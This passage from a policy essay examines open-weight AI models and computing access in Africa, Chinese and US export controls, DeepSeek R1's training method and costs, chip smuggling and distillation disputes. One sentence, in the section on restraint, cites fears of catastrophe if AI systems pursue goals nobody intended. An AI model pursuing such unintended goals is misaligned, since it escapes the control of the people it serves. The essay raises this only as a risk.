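The actual requirements are higher, because the computer also needs memory for the text it is processing. Servers typically hold eight chips, so a model that needs nine chips needs two servers. Fully retraining a model takes several times more memory than running it, though developers can avoid most of the extra memory use by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged.

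Many of Zindi's 95% could therefore run the smallest model in the table on a laptop they already own. A startup with $1,000 a month could rent one H100 for about 74 hours and adapt a small model, but the same money would run the 671-billion-weight model for only eight hours. That model suits a university, ministry or company with its own servers, and the largest one suits a national facility or a big firm. So outsiders can run small published models almost anywhere, but running one near the frontier takes an organisation with a substantial budget.

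### Shared computers and competing hosts

Few users need eighteen chips to themselves all day. A hosting company can load a large model once and serve thousands of customers, who each pay for a small share. If the licence allows it, any company can host published weights, so hosts compete on price and customers can move the same work to another host. A developer with a laptop and a modest budget can use even the largest open models this way. But the developer's data goes to someone else's computers, and a host can still refuse a customer.

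Public computing centres can offer more control. The Decoder reports that governments in India and Brazil are funding local data centres and models, and that India rents GPUs from a public pool to startups and researchers at subsidised prices. A university using such a pool has to compete for time on the chips but does not have to buy them. In Africa, IDRC, a Canadian funder of development research, is supporting a shared cluster for university AI research. Cassava Technologies plans five data centres on the continent but estimates they will meet only a fraction of the need.

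Tsado and Lee estimate that $1 million in cloud credits would support ten startups for two years, while the same money spent on GPUs installed in Africa would support 15 for at least five years, with twice the daily use. Their prices are hard to reconcile. They say $1,000 a month buys two hours a day on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, which works out at about $17 an hour, but elsewhere they budget $5,000 a month for five hours a day, or about $33 an hour. Owning GPUs is also worthwhile only if people use them, and Tsado and Miller (2025) warn that new African data centres could sit empty without affordable GPUs, relevant data, reliable power and customers.

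Electricity limits training more than use. Rwanda can generate about 406 megawatts, so a single 100-megawatt AI facility would use about a quarter of its capacity. Running one of the largest open models on eighteen 1,200-watt chips would take about 22 kilowatts before cooling. A country can therefore run these models long before it has the power to train one. The supply must still be steady, and the Brookings essay reports that countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year.

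### A new kind of dependence

Ololade Shonubi argues that open-source AI gives African countries model weights without the computers, local data and trained people that make them useful. In Shonubi's view, whoever owns the computers holds the power, so a country that runs open models on foreign infrastructure becomes dependent on the owners of that infrastructure. The paper reviews existing research and acknowledges that treating Africa as a single case hides large differences between countries. But the distribution of computing power fits the argument. The World Bank reports that in June 2025 high-income countries hosted 86% of the world's top 500 supercomputers and 97% of their capacity.

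Moore and Tieru (2026), in *The Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence in Sub-Saharan Africa*, also warn of lock-in to foreign companies' products. They want governments to take critical computing infrastructure out of private hands and free local startups from having to use foreign clouds. Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, concludes from research in Kenya that pursuing digital sovereignty can deepen dependence. Shonubi proposes collective action among African states, modeled on the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African countries, though this is more a strategic idea than a worked-out policy.

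These critics are right that downloading a model does not make a country sovereign. Their case against open weights is weaker, because a customer of a closed model usually depends on foreign computers too, and also needs the owner's permission. Open weights remove the need for permission but do not solve the other problems. The bigger danger is that a government treats free models as a substitute for spending on electricity, training and data. Kapoor similarly argues that enthusiasm for adopting AI can divert resources from structural problems in health and education.

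### Relying on Chinese models

Most of the strongest open models now come from China, so developers who use them to avoid depending on American companies may come to depend on Chinese ones. They can keep using the models they have already downloaded but may not get later ones. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

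China's draft export controls of October 2026, which exempt technology that is already public, are milder than that. A commerce ministry spokesperson told the Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, so developers could publish almost as soon as they filed. Putting a lightweight version of a restricted model on a local device would not count as an export. Small models, the ones most people in poorer countries can run themselves, would therefore face the fewest obstacles.

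The draft's technical thresholds include more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute and more than 2 trillion weights, according to 玉渊谭天. The largest model in the table above would exceed the second threshold. Models trained on what China classes as core data could not leave the country, whatever their size. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered under the interim rules and gone ahead with open releases, according to the same commentary.

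A notice from China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect. The public consultation closed on 15 November. Officials who now grant licences automatically could later start refusing them. The ministry also promises extra help to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, so access to new models could come to depend on diplomatic ties.

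Losing access to later models would matter more for some uses than others. A model that answers questions about pregnancy would work as well as before, although its medical information would become outdated. A bank would be worse off, because its attackers might have newer models.

### An interest in restraint

Access is only part of what is at stake for these countries. Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI, meaning systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, would pose particular dangers in the Global South. Many poorer countries have built their exports on cheap labour, and foreign companies could automate the call-centre and IT work they now send there. Repressive governments would get better surveillance tools in places where courts and regulators are often weak. Armed conflicts could become more destructive. They also fear mass manipulation, the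 further subordination of local cultures, and catastrophe if AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended.

Open weights make some of these dangers worse. Because the developer can't cut off access, a clinic can rely on the model, but so can a government spying on its opponents. The threat to jobs has less to do with openness, since a company can automate a call centre just as well with a closed model.

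Abungu and colleagues doubt that national rules alone would achieve much, because people can use a virtual private network to get around a block on an online service. A government would find it even harder to block a file that people can copy and run offline. Abungu and colleagues urge Global South countries to act while highly capable AI is still in development, by appointing expert groups to study it and forming coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. Such a coalition could reasonably ask developers to keep publishing the small models that clinics and schools can run, and to let its own evaluators help test the most powerful models before anyone releases their weights.

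## DeepSeek R1 and whether controls hold or only exclude

Supporters and critics of the exclusion argument have both cited DeepSeek's release of R1. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. A week later, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people concluded that a Chinese company had matched the American labs for less than $6 million despite the chip controls.

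### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released a month earlier. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process each piece of text, which saves much computation. DeepSeek then trained the base version of V3 by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

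DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first experiment called R1-Zero. For each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 attempts and a program checked the results. Nobody gave it worked solutions to imitate. The training method compared each attempt's reward, *r*, with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

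R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning, and in the last stage also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), R1 scored 71.5% on a set of very hard science questions, compared with 75.7% for OpenAI's o1, and 65.9% on a programming benchmark, compared with 63.4% for o1.

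DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which *LLMs4All* (2025) describes as permissive. People had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by the time the *Nature* paper came out, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous figure is the cost of training V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* complains that public discussion often confuses that run with the reinforcement learning that followed. DeepSeek published the two costs separately, in hours of use of Nvidia's H800 chip at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

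| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The reasoning stage took only about 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3 and R1 combined. Anyone who already had a model as good as V3 could have afforded the chip time.

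DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the sum excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Because the sum is hours multiplied by rent, it also excludes salaries. DeepSeek had many more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, about 24 times as many, and put their spending on servers at $1.63 billion. Nobody has confirmed these estimates. Companies also reuse chips for years, so it would be wrong to count the cost of the whole stock toward one model.

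DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. By mid-2022 it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a number only four other companies in China could match. So R1 was the work of a rich and experienced company and is poor evidence of what a small lab can do.

### Why DeepSeek could buy the chips

In October 2022 the US government banned the export to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia could comply by reducing only the connection speed. It did this to the A100 by blowing tiny fuses on finished chips, and sold the result as the A800. It made the H800 from the newer H100 with minor re-engineering.

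Gregory Allen tells this history in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule was not working as intended, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023. In the meantime, Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China, not all of them AI chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed DeepSeek's H800s arrived before the ban.

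### Did the controls fail?

*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025) argues that the controls backfired. They forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, while American companies with almost unlimited chips feel little pressure to do the same. Once China can also make advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the better methods. The article adds that a black market supplies controlled chips and that Chinese companies can remotely use computers in other countries. It recommends that the United States try to advance faster than its rivals instead of trying to slow them down.

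CSIS and RAND, a US research organisation, blame the first version of the rules. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that DeepSeek would have struggled more if the government had banned the H800 promptly, because it would have had to use the H20, which has 6.7 times less computing power than the H100. V3's main run took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. As a rough calculation from the 6.7 figure, the same number of H20s would have needed about a year, but some 13,700 could have finished in the same time. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000. If that estimate is right, a faster ban would have made V3 more expensive and left fewer chips for experiments, but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

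In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that V3's low cost needed no special explanation. He described V3's performance as close to that of American models 7 to 10 months older. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best American models of the previous year. Together, these estimates imply that V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as those models. Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, and Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars.

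Amodei runs a competitor and would not give the exact cost, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. But his fourfold rate agrees with RAND's figures. According to RAND, better algorithms halve the necessary computing power every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and better hardware doubles performance for the same money every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplied together, these come to about four. The factor of two for quality is Amodei's own judgement. Without it, V3 looks somewhat cheaper than the trend, but the saving is far less than the hundredfold that the headlines implied.

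The claim that scarcity speeds up innovation is therefore weaker than it looked in January 2025. American labs were pursuing efficiency too, and had plenty of financial reason to. Lin and Heim point out that if having less computing power produced better research, small startups would lead the field. Scarcity probably did influence which efficiencies DeepSeek looked for, because many of its techniques suit chips with slow connections between them. But that doesn't mean China is further ahead than it would have been with unlimited H100s. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

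### What has happened since

Also in his essay, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. That forecast has a year left to run, but a nearer-term one has held up poorly. Amodei thought several companies could make good reasoning models only because the technique was new, and that this would quickly change as spending rose. Nearly two years later, Chinese open-weight models are still only months behind.

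American officials attribute this mainly to distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens of text from American models. The agencies called distillation itself legitimate but described these campaigns as malicious and the core of the companies' strategy. They also alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation to train V3 and R1.

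DeepSeek's account of its training data contradicts this only in part. The company says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not deliberately add such answers in the final phase of that training. The answers already in the data could explain why DeepSeek's early models often identified themselves as ChatGPT, which CSIS treats as strong evidence of distillation. But DeepSeek's account does not rule out that it used the outputs of American models in later fine-tuning.

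China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also accused Washington of wanting a monopoly over computing power. Chinese officials had been slightly more accommodating in private talks that July. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*).

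Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published evidence that would settle how much each factor contributed. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or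 remove the need for advanced chips.

Those chips have kept reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He had long denied this (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that the US government is investigating. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In his written testimony, Huang conceded that no company can stop smuggling on its own (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

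Huang's testimony establishes that chips are smuggled but not how many, and the effect of the controls depends on the number. Amodei argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips would be physically difficult to move. By mid-2024, journalists had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China. At the roughly $20,000 a chip that Amodei's figures imply, $800 million would buy 40,000 chips. This estimate is a minimum and more than two years old, but it is far below a million.

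The demand for smuggled Nvidia chips also suggests that Chinese chips have not replaced them. Smugglers had little business while Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China. In February 2025 Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Xi Jinping that his worries about China's lack of advanced chips had eased, and said he was leading a network of 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. But CSIS expected Huawei and its manufacturer to be limited to older production methods for many years. The US government apparently still thinks Nvidia's chips matter, since it announced further restrictions on them in November 2026.

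So the first half of the exclusion argument, that controls fail against strong rivals, is right if success means keeping China far from the frontier, but doubtful if it means making China's progress slower and more expensive. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users when R1 became popular. CSIS thinks the most likely cause was a lack of chips, though the company blamed cyberattacks.

### What R1 did not test

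R1 tested chip controls in their early, leaky form, but not a ban on publishing weights, because no such ban existed. DeepSeek did use American open weights. Two of the six smaller models it released with R1 are versions of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and the other four are based on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban on publication might have prevented the two Llama models, but it would not have prevented R1, which DeepSeek built on its own base model.

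Licensing transfers of closed weights would not have helped either. A licence requirement can stop an American company from moving its model to a data centre abroad, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from training its own model and giving it away. R1 therefore supports a narrow version of Zuckerberg's claim, that America cannot keep models of a given level from the rest of the world for long if another country is able and willing to publish them. How long America can keep the very best models to itself is a separate question, and depends partly on chips.

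### Did the diffusion rule exclude the weak?

The AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's framework of January 2025, is the obvious test of the second half of the argument, that controls mainly shut out weaker countries and users. None of its 18 favoured partners was African, and as written, its limits on everyone else look much like the exclusion critics describe.

But two exemptions protected ordinary users. Anyone could still download published weights, including R1's. The rule also let a buyer outside the partner countries order up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, unless the destination was under an arms embargo. That is nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, and far more than the eighteen that can hold the largest open models. The price of the chips would have limited a university in Nairobi long before the rule did.

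The rule was withdrawn early, so nobody knows how it would have worked in practice, and it cannot be the reason Africa has so few chips. The Zindi figures on that shortage date from 2024.

The Bureau clearly intended some exclusion, since it chose limits that would keep most countries from building frontier models. Amodei hopes the United States and its allies will take a long-lasting lead, although he adds that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits. Critics worried about concentration object to the goal of such a lead, so their objection would stand even if the controls worked perfectly.

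The burden on countries that had nothing to do with smuggling is better described as a side effect. Lin and Heim say the rule was meant to address smuggling and Chinese data centres abroad, and country-wide limits gave governments a reason to help. Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one year but the shipping address for only 2%. It has since arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle chips, and CSIS suggests that fear of second-tier status may have been one reason. Rwanda has no comparable trade to police, so the same pressure would achieve much less. But exempting it altogether might lead smugglers to move their business there.

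Part of this burden was avoidable, because the government could judge buyers in any country by their own records and check where their chips are. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. If such checks prove reliable, there is less reason to limit whole countries. The checks will have to be hard to fool, because smugglers have already copied serial numbers onto other servers to deceive inspectors.

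Efforts to stop distillation could shut people out in a similar way. The three US agencies say that Chinese companies get around geographic restrictions through a grey market of proxies. If American labs respond by blocking more countries or demanding more proof of identity, well-funded companies will pay for better proxies, but a student in a blocked country may lose access and find open weights more valuable as a result.

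### Chip controls and open models together

Zuckerberg, who argued in 2024 that closing off American models would not work, now supports chip controls while opposing limits on foreign open models. The two positions are compatible. A chip in an American data centre is not available to a Chinese lab, so withholding chips can slow China's next model. Forbidding Americans to download a Chinese model, however, would still leave China with that model. Chip controls also fit his argument that better-equipped defenders can keep attackers in check.

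He has more trouble reconciling chip controls with his own releases, which give Chinese developers the results of training runs they might not have had the chips to do themselves. Meta can reply that Chinese developers now have good models of their own, which was less true in 2024. The controls also help keep frontier training in the hands of a few American companies, including Meta.
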